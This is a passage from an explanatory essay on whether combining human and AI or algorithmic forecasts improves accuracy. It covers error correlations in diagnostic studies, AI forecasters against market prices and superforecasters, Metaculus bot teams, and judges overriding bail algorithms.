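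| Task | AI system | Clinicians' accuracy | AI's accuracy | Correlation of correctness | Clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 0.04 | 73% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 0.35 | 33% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 0.01 | 78% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 0.16 | 57% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 0.37 | 46% |
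| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 0.13 | 73% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 0.36 | 52% |

Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so the experimenters decided which cases the "AI" would get wrong. The correlation would be near zero if they spread its errors at random and higher if they put them on difficult cases. The 0.04 for knee MRI is therefore weak evidence of how the errors of radiologists and real software are related.

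The spinal X-ray study used a real system, and its correlation of 0.01 suggests near independence, but it had only 12 images. The AI was wrong in 22% of the readings, or two or three images, so one more image that both the AI and the orthopaedists got wrong could have changed the result considerably. The table of counts in Campagner and colleagues also doesn't match the stated samples. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays should produce 84 readings, but the table's counts add up to 288. The table also has 1,548 MRI readings instead of 1,440, and 840 ECG readings instead of 420.

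The colorectal study provides much stronger evidence. In it, 21 endoscopists each judged 504 video clips, and the counts add up to 10,580 readings, four fewer than expected. If the AI gave every endoscopist the same answer on each clip, it was wrong on about 136 clips, a reasonable number for estimating a correlation. The endoscopists and the AI were both wrong in 13.0% of readings, about twice the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent. When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists were right only about half the time.

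Campagner and colleagues first assume that a human's and an AI's answers are independent given the correct answer. They call this setting idealised and prove their main results about complementarity without assuming independence. The colorectal counts are hard to reconcile with the assumption, unless both humans and AI were much more accurate on one type of lesion than on the other. Multiplying the error rates to predict the benefit of a second reader would have given half as many joint errors as there were.

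### Why people and models make the same mistakes

The most obvious reason human and model errors are correlated is that some cases are hard for everyone. A polyp may be out of focus, or a synthetic photograph may contain no visible flaw. People and models that work from the same evidence will tend to fail on the same cases, even if they process it in entirely different ways.

Models also learn from people. Language models train on human writing, which includes people's forecasts and the reasons for them. Many diagnostic systems train on experts' labels, so they can learn the experts' habitual mistakes. If the same kind of expert also sets the correct answers for the evaluation, mistakes that the model and the human experts share are scored as correct. The measured error correlation can then be too low, whereas random mistakes in the recorded answers would make it too high.

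Giving a model people's forecasts or reasoning can further increase the correlation between its errors and theirs. In one of Byun and Wilder's prompts on ForecastBench, GPT-5 received a summary of the human forecasts and was told to correct for their likely error. The error correlation rose to 0.995, and the model's MSE rose from 0.451 to 0.506, close to the human MSE of 0.514. In another prompt, the model received a person's reasoning and was told to reason differently, and the correlation rose to 0.985. Withholding the background information that people had seen left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.967. The doubts about this dataset apply here too, but telling the model to differ from people did not make its forecasts independent of theirs.

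Different models have even more in common with each other. The four in the photograph study came from three companies, yet each called an image synthetic only when the evidence was very strong. Tan and colleagues suggest that training may discourage models from confidently calling a real picture fake, and that the training data may contain few images from the newest generators. A shared threshold produces shared errors, even when the models can tell real and synthetic images apart more accurately than they do in their answers. When the researchers ranked images by the models' confidence that they were synthetic, Gemini 3 Flash put a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A different threshold would have changed the models' answers, and therefore the correlations.

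The older networks in the picture-sorting experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also had more in common with each other than with people.

### Why they make different ones

People and models sometimes judge the same image by different cues. In the photograph study, about one in five human explanations mentioned intuition, and a similar share mentioned everyday experience. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant called it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models called it real with high confidence. GPT-5.1's explanation mentioned only the natural look of the textures and lighting.

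The same habits can make people less accurate. People called 51.3% of the real receipts synthetic, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. The models accepted every real receipt as real. People were least accurate on receipts, at 60.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash was most accurate on them, at 90.0%. Someone who knew this could rely more on the model for receipts. But explanations are imperfect evidence of what led to a judgment, and the researchers used another language model to classify them.

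People may also have private information, such as what a patient said or what a visitor saw in the cafés near the museum. The photograph experiment excluded such information by showing participants only the image. A real dispute would also include testimony, other exhibits and the history of the parties. Human errors could be more independent of the model's there than in the experiment, provided that the model doesn't have the same information.

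The last source of difference is human inconsistency. People get tired, misread a figure or give different answers to the same case on different days. These errors are unrelated to the model's, so they lower the error correlation, but they contain no information, so a low correlation is not a goal in itself. When an unlimited panel replaced the single judge in the earlier example, the best weight on the human forecast almost doubled, although its error correlation with the model rose from 0.3 to 0.42.

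## Does adding a weaker forecaster help in real forecasting?

Error correlations indicate whether adding a weaker forecaster should help, but combining real forecasts and scoring the result tests this more directly. Such tests were possible early on in businesses, where managers forecast sales by judgment and simple statistical models forecast the same sales from company databases.

### Managers and database models

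Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined a model's forecasts with a manager's in five business situations. In all five, the combination was more accurate than either alone. They tested the combinations by cross-validation, using cases left out of the fitting. The combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better single source.

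These two figures imply an R² of about 0.56 for the better source and 0.65 for the combination. The unexplained share of the variation therefore fell from about 44% to 35%, or by a fifth. Averaging the two airline forecasts of 1953 reduced the MSE by a similar proportion.

Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb that gives the manager and the model equal weight. One of their settings was a fashion catalogue, where buyers predict how many of each garment customers will order. Equal weights are safe only when the two sources are similarly accurate. Managers and the simple database models of 1990 may have been close enough in accuracy, but a much better model today might be too far ahead of the managers, even if they know as much as they did then.

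To explain why the combination works, Blattberg and Hoch developed a method for isolating managerial intuition. The usual approach is to regress the manager's past forecasts on the variables in the model and treat whatever the regression can't reproduce as intuition. Suppose the model predicts sales of 900 for a coat and the buyer predicts 1,200. If the buyer's past forecasts suggest the buyer would normally predict 1,000 for a coat with the same price and sales history, the other 200 is intuition. The buyer's intuition is valuable if garments for which it is positive tend to sell better than the model predicts. This is the earlier condition that, for a calibrated model, the human's forecast must correlate with the model residual.

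This split also affects what information managers should receive. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) describes a field experiment in the music industry, where forecasters predicted where new pop singles would enter the Top 100. The researchers varied whether forecasters saw historical data, contextual data about the release, or both. The human forecasts on their own were best when people saw both. But when the researchers combined them with a statistical forecast, it was better to give people only the contextual data.

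The model already makes good use of the history, so a person who also studies it partly repeats the model's work. Seifert and colleagues found that people were best at spotting patterns the linear model didn't capture when they had the context but not the history. A company that chose its forecasting procedure by testing people's forecasts without the model's would therefore have given people the wrong information for a combined forecast.

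### An AI system and a market price

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast of the event's probability. The price pools the judgments of many people, some of whom may use models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combined market prices with forecasts from an AI system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs.

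In Alur and colleagues' system, several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. Another copy looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues tested the system on two sets of market questions. The first came from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts for five dates while each market was open. The second was 76 questions that ForecastBench had taken from prediction markets.

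For each set, they found the two non-negative weights, summing to one, that gave the lowest Brier score. They then scored the combination on each question using weights fitted to the other questions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Heavily traded markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 1,610 | 76 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
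| Market price's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Weight on the AI | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Weight on the price | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |
| Combined Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |

In the heavily traded markets, the AI's forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave a Brier score about 4% lower than the price alone. For example, if the price implied a 60% probability and the AI's forecast was 30%, the combined forecast was about 50%.

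We can estimate the error correlation from the scores and weights. Ignoring bias, a best weight of 0.33 implies that the errors have a covariance of about 0.096 and a correlation of 0.81, which is below the break-even value of √(0.111/0.126), or 0.94. The same covariance implies a combined Brier score of 0.106, which matches the reported score. Much of the correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves.

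A simple average would have scored about 0.107, almost as well as the fitted weights. Alur and colleagues could have obtained most of the gain without fitting weights, because the price and the AI were close in accuracy. Their test of the difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.057, so it isn't certain that the AI was the weaker forecaster.

One reason for caution about the gain is that the five forecasts for each market share an outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide less evidence than forecasts of 1,610 separate events would. If the confidence intervals treat the forecasts as independent, the intervals are too narrow.

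The other reason is that Alur and colleagues ran the system after the events had happened. They tried to restrict its searches to earlier material, but web pages change. In one case, a search limited to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. Leaked outcomes would make the AI's forecasts appear to add information missing from the market's, which is what a positive weight is supposed to measure.

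Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. On ForecastBench, changing the forecasts for all heavily flagged questions to 50% raised the Brier score by 0.0007, which is small compared with the improvement of about 0.005 from combining. But leaks can have a much larger effect. When the researchers used a different language model on the heavily traded markets, it had a Brier score of 0.108, apparently beating the market price. They rejected the result after finding that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

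A live test avoids this problem. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues had the AI system forecast open markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111. This supports the system's accuracy, but the sample was too small to show which was better. The researchers reported no score for the two combined, so the test doesn't show whether adding the system's forecast improves on the price alone.

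### When the AI has already seen the price

On the ForecastBench questions, the price was the weaker forecaster, and adding it made the AI's score worse. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price contains no signal beyond the AI's forecasts. This conclusion has two problems.

First, the sample is small. With 76 questions, the confidence interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, so the price might be useless or might deserve more than half the weight. The best fixed weights can't do worse than the AI alone on the questions used to fit them. The combination scored 0.079 instead of 0.075 because the weight for each question came from the other 75, and errors in those weights worsened the score more than the price could improve it.

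The second problem is that the AI had probably seen the price already. In a separate experiment on the same 76 questions, Alur and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without the price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price but no search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| AI with search but no price | 0.085 |
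| AI with search and the price | 0.075 |

Alur and colleagues don't specify which version they combined with the price, but its score of 0.075 matches the version that had received the price. If they used that version, the test measured whether the price adds anything to a forecast that already reflects it. A weight near zero would then mean that the AI had used the price well, and giving the price more weight would count it twice.

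Showing the AI the price lowered its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, a reduction of about 12%. So the price seems to have been quite useful, even though it was less accurate than the AI. The AI took the price into account in its own reasoning; the two forecasts weren't combined with a formula.

A fairer test of a formula would combine the price with the forecast of the AI that hadn't seen it. If their errors had the same correlation as in the heavily traded markets, 0.81, the best combination would give the price about a third of the weight and score about 0.081. That would be better than the AI without the price, at 0.085, but worse than the AI that had seen it, at 0.075. The correlation on these questions could well be different, so this is only a rough estimate.

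Alur and colleagues also don't state whether the AI saw prices in the heavily traded markets. Whether it did matters less there, because the question is whether the AI adds information to the price, not the reverse. A positive weight on the AI is evidence that it adds information, even if it started from the price. But it would be a mistake to treat the AI and the price as independent forecasts.

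### Who is the weaker forecaster in 2026?

Studies of formulas and experts usually treat the human as the weaker forecaster. But the best human forecasters were clearly better than AI systems at forecasting world events until recently. They are often called superforecasters, after the people with the strongest records in forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary rankings.

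The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute warns becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The market questions also measure something narrower than they seem to, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a post written under a pseudonym, explains. The superforecasters had the market price in front of them, and AI systems can receive it too. Their scores therefore depend partly on the price and partly on what they added to it. Dominus calculated how well someone would do by simply copying the price, using ForecastBench's index, on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50:

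| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models gained more than 16 points from seeing the market price, but simply copying it would have scored better. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

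Dominus describes the score for copying the price as the score for adding nothing to it. That is true of someone who copies, but a forecaster who scores lower may still add something. In the heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues' system was also less accurate than the price, yet the best combination of the two still gave the system a third of the weight. To find out which of the 442 add something, each one would need an encompassing test against the price.

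The forecasting platform Metaculus made a more direct comparison from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and ten of the best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. The bot team's average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had been −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025.

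The professionals were still ahead, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. They did better individually than the team scores suggest, with nine of the ten ranking above every bot. The bots therefore apparently gained more from being combined than the professionals did. But these rankings compare many forecasters on few questions, so luck will have affected the order.

The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on those with numerical answers. There were only 21 continuous numerical questions, so this is at most a hint that the weights should depend on the type of question.

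### Would superforecasters and AI do better together?

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (early 2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and analysis, makes two kinds of argument for using both.

Some of the article's objections are to the comparison itself. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, while developers can enter new AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the superforecasters by luck. ForecastBench also leaves out much of what human forecasters do, such as working in teams, updating their forecasts and deciding which questions to ask. These objections are reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a problem. But the article's figures showing superforecasters well ahead on market questions predate the July results.

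Good Judgment also claims that AI has an advantage where data are plentiful, while people do better when data are scarce and conditions are changing. If this is right, the two should make their largest errors on different questions, which would lower their error correlation. But the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the article contains no score for a combined forecast.

When people and an AI are equally accurate, a simple average of their forecasts helps at any error correlation below 1, so the case for combining them doesn't have to assume that people have special strengths. Even at a correlation of 0.9, averaging would lower the Brier score by 5%. Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 498 original ForecastBench questions, scoring 0.108 and 0.111. The break-even correlation for those scores is about 0.98, so the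 superforecasters could have improved the AI's forecasts despite being slightly less accurate.

If AI continues to improve, the break-even correlation will fall. If the AI's Brier score were 0.08 and the humans' were still 0.111, the break-even correlation would be 0.85, not far above the 0.81 estimated for the AI and the market price. People could stay as well informed as they are now and still add less to the combination, because the AI's forecast would already include more of what they know.

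We can't tell from the rankings which of these situations we are in. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and the current AI systems have no questions in common, so nobody can calculate an error correlation between them. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts for the same 99 questions, but its published analysis compares the teams without scoring a combination. An equal mixture of the two would have scored at least halfway between them, and higher if they often disagreed. One team won more often and the other won by larger margins, which suggests that they did disagree, but we don't know how much combining them would have helped.

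Until someone reports such a score, the closest substitute is the result of combining the AI's forecasts with prices from heavily traded markets. That result is encouraging, but a market price is harder to improve on than one professional's opinion, and it is less purely a human forecast.

### Why large teams of bots got worse

Adding weaker forecasters helped only up to a point when Metaculus tested bot teams of different sizes. It built the teams by always adding the next-best bot, as judged on other questions. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten all scored about −2. Beyond ten members, the teams got worse until their performance levelled off at around 50 members.

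The formulas for combining forecasts explain this pattern. A simple average gives a new member the same influence as everyone else. Suppose a team has n equally accurate bots, any two of which have an error correlation of r. A new bot has the same correlation with each of them, and its RMSE is k times theirs. Adding it to the average reduces the error only if

k² + 2nrk < (2n + 1)(r + (1 − r)/n)

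When the team has only one member, this condition is the same as the earlier one for a simple average of two forecasts. The table shows how much larger the new bot's RMSE can be before adding the bot makes the team's forecast less accurate.

| Bots already in the team | Error correlation of 0.5 | Error correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |

A larger team has already averaged out much of its members' separate noise, so a newcomer has less to contribute and must be almost as accurate as the others. But when bots are added in order of tournament ranking, each is weaker than the last. The decline in the team's accuracy levels off because a single newcomer hardly changes the average of 50 forecasts. The formula is only a guide to the Metaculus results, since the platform used medians for yes-or-no questions and the bots in a team weren't equally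 accurate.

Better weights could in principle prevent the decline by giving useless bots a weight of zero, but in practice there are too many weights to estimate accurately. By Elliott and Liao's rule, fitting weights for 173 bots to the tournament's 297 questions would raise the error by more than half, even in favourable conditions. For ten bots, the increase would be about 3%.

Averaging repeated forecasts from the same language model removes random variation but adds little information. Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from their AI for each of the original ForecastBench questions. The Brier score fell from 0.118 to 0.114, which implies an error correlation of about 0.96 between two runs. An unlimited number of runs would improve the score by only another 0.0005. Combining the AI's forecast with the market price produced a similar proportional gain with only two forecasts.

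Some bot makers already choose models partly because their forecasts differ. The best open-source bot in the Metaculus tournament, which finished 11th, combines several language models and includes xAI's Grok because its forecasts have a low correlation with the others'. Metaculus suggests testing this approach more widely. It chose bots for its own teams strictly by rank, so it would have left out a bot that was excellent on one type of question but poor overall.

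## Do judges and content reviewers add information to an algorithm's prediction?

Forecasting platforms keep every forecaster's numbers, so anyone can combine them later and score the result. Courts and hospitals often keep only a decision, such as releasing a defendant or admitting a patient. A decision can still show whether the person had information that the algorithm lacked. Among defendants with the same risk score, those the judge trusted may miss court less often than those the judge doubted. If so, the judge has added information. For a calibrated algorithm, this amounts to the earlier condition that the human's forecast must correlate with the model residual.

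### Swapping doctors' decisions

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to emergency doctors' decisions about 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of discharge.

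By this measure the doctors were not very accurate. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. Their decisions were right 55% of the time and missed 1% of the adverse outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed 2% of the adverse outcomes. Admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed 27%.

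The test asks whether the doctors could tell apart patients who looked identical to the score:

1. Find pairs of patients who match on all nine characteristics, or as nearly as possible.
2. Count the wrong decisions among all the patients in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one the doctors made for the other. Then count the wrong decisions again.
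4. Repeat the third step many times, here 1,000. The share of these shuffled records with fewer errors than the real one, with ties settled at random, is roughly the p-value.

If the doctors used only the nine characteristics, plus some random variation, swapping the decisions for two matching patients makes no difference to the number of errors on average. If the doctors also used something relevant that the score leaves out, swapping tends to add errors.

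| Pairs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

All but 265 of the 1,808 pairs match exactly. Most pairs can't show whether the doctors chose correctly, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Among the 1,000 exactly matching pairs, only 44 had one admission, one discharge and one adverse outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. Guessing would have been right in about 22.

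This is strong evidence that the doctors had information that the score doesn't include. That information might include whether a patient takes blood-thinning medication, which a doctor can ask about. The test doesn't measure how much a combined rule would improve predictions, and a better algorithm could also include the medication.

The definition of an adverse outcome may also make the doctors' decisions look more accurate than they were. A patient whose bleeding would have stopped on its own might still have an urgent procedure if admitted. That procedure counts as an adverse outcome, so the admission looks correct. The same patient would have counted as healthy if discharged. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because other specialists decide on the procedures and because the hospital records show readmissions. It could still account for some of the 42 pairs.

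### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Two X-rays are never identical, so matching doesn't work for images. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use groups of cases in which no model from a chosen class, such as all the models a hospital could realistically use, can predict the outcome much better than a constant. A group is *indistinguishable* if, within it, the covariance between the outcome and any of these models' predictions is at most a small number α. They then fit a line in each group that predicts the outcome from the human's forecast.

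If c is the covariance between the human's forecast and the outcome in a group, the line's MSE is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4c² − 2α

The first term comes from ordinary regression. Fitting a line to the human's forecast reduces the MSE by c² divided by the variance of that forecast. A forecast between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most one quarter, so the reduction is at least 4c². The second term allows for the small amount that the models can still predict within the group. When c is zero, the fitted line is flat and the human's forecast gets no weight.

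Alur and colleagues analyzed 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists and algorithms were about equally accurate overall. But all eight algorithms answered yes on 148 X-rays, so their answers couldn't distinguish between these patients. Within this group, the first radiologist correctly answered yes for 84.0% of the patients who had a collapse and no for 42.9% of those who didn't.

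These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 didn't. The algorithms were right about 106 patients, the first radiologist about 107, and the second radiologist about 97. Replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have produced at most one more correct answer, even though the radiologists' answers contained information. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had a collapse, compared with 49% when the answer was no. Reporting those two probabilities instead of 72% for everyone lowers the Brier score in this group from 0.203 to 0.187.

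In another task from the same paper, people were clearly less accurate than a model at predicting from a photograph of a group whether it had solved an escape-room puzzle. The most accurate set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, while the model, which used 33 features of each photograph, was right 72.2% of the time. But among photographs with similar model forecasts, people's predictions correlated with the outcome.

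The people saw the whole photograph, whereas the model had only the 33 features. A current model that takes images as input, like those in the study of synthetic evidence, might detect some of what the people saw. Whether a person adds information therefore depends on the algorithm. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), the relevant question is often whether human judgment improves the best algorithm feasible in a given setting.

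### Broken legs

Meehl's 1954 book gives a famous example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person who hears about this one can see that he is unlikely to go.

The example works because the fact and its effect are both certain. Most reasons for departing from a formula are weaker. A defendant may seem evasive or have an address in another state, and either could matter a little or not at all. Almost every case has some unusual detail, so people who look for reasons to make an exception will usually find one. The formula may also already account for the detail through a related variable.

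False exceptions can do more harm than correct ones do good. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 contain a real exception, or "broken leg", and the formula gets all 10 wrong but is right in 90% of the others. A person spots nine of the ten and corrects them, but also sees a broken leg in 5% of the ordinary cases, or about 50. By reversing the formula in those cases, the person makes about 45 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The overall result is about 31 more errors than the formula would have made alone. To break even, the person could make false exceptions in only about 11 of the 990 ordinary cases.

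People could learn to override the algorithm less often if they found out which overrides were mistakes. But a judge who jails a low-risk defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers have the same difficulty, which they call the *selective-labels problem*. Court records show what happened after a defendant was released, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

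Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the records, but the judge can tell that 100 of them have a 10% risk of missing court and the other 100 have a 50% risk. The judge jails the higher-risk group, and 10 of the 100 released defendants miss court. The records would look the same if all 200 had a 10% risk and the judge had jailed half of them at random, so we can't tell from the records whether the judge knew anything more about the defendants' risk.

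An algorithm trained on these records would predict a 10% risk for all 200. If the judge was skilled and the court released everyone on the algorithm's advice, 60 people would miss court instead of the predicted 20. So researchers can overrate an algorithm if they assume jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same characteristics.

This is also why no one can measure the error correlation between judges and algorithms directly from court data. The judge released the defendant in every case with a known outcome. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, discusses a further obstacle, which is that judges' decisions can reflect more than their forecasts. At sentencing, for example, a judge may jail someone as a punishment or to deter others, whatever the risk of another crime. Bail is easier to study because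 in some places the law allows judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial.

### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. Some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so the defendants of different judges can be compared. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%. From the people the lenient judge released, the algorithm selects the riskiest to jail, until only 80% of that judge's defendants remain released. If this remaining group causes fewer problems than the people the strict judge released, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge. The comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants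 would have done, because the outcomes are known for everyone the lenient judge released.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the algorithm could have reduced crime (here mostly missed court appearances) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk defendants whose latest charge was minor.

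The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" uses the recorded facts much as the judges do, but leaves out everything else that influenced them, including private information and passing moods. Blattberg and Hoch separated managers' intuition from the rest of their forecasts in a similar way. Following the predicted judge would have reduced crime more than following the real judges, so whatever the judges added to the recorded facts made their decisions worse on balance.

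The judges' private information may still have been useful. If their decisions were numerical forecasts, we could ask how much weight the part left out of the model deserved. The judges gave it full weight. As shown earlier, a combination helps for any weight between zero and twice the best one, so full weight does harm whenever the best weight is below one half. The judges may therefore have noticed things that mattered but reacted to them at least twice as strongly as they should have.

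### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases, overriding 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations. If each override was a response to a decisive fact that the algorithm didn't have, such facts were very common.

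A judge might override the algorithm just because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They measured *misconduct*, defined as a released defendant missing court or being arrested again before the case ended.

The algorithm's misconduct rate again had to be estimated because some outcomes were missing. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% if every defendant were released. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below various risk scores. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just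 over 80% of the total.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. This is higher than the estimate for releasing everyone, so the jailed defendants would apparently have behaved better than the released ones. The figures imply that about 9% of jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, although the standard error of this estimate is about 6 percentage points. At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm.

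After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. The standard errors are 6 and 14 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

These results depend on the method for filling in the missing outcomes. Without the random assignment of cases, the researchers could only have calculated a range by assuming that none or all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst for the remaining defendants, still puts that share at 87% or more.

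The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this seems to be more than luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjustment for chance. Experience, law degrees and political affiliation didn't predict which judges were better. The only significant predictor was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

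Angelova and colleagues then built predicted judges like those in the New York study, but separately for the two groups. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as the New York judges had, while the skilled judges did better than the model of theirs. So both groups used private information, but it improved only the skilled judges' decisions.

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money. These explanations are only suggestive, because the skilled group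 is small and the researchers couldn't reliably classify every judge.

All these judges saw the algorithm's recommendation before they decided, and seeing it can change a decision. Another bail study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results for the 62 judges therefore measure what judges add by overriding the algorithm, which may differ from what their independent forecasts would add to a formula.

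Other studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review suggest that neither judges nor algorithms are always better. Rambachan (2024) re-analysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler risk tool, misclassified defendants more often than judges did and recommended cash bail too readily.

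### More information and faster feedback

Unlike court records, experiments can show how people would do with different information. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but in three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate than people.

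In the original experiment, participants learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Real judges work in conditions closer to those without feedback, because outcomes take months to become known and are never observed for people in jail.

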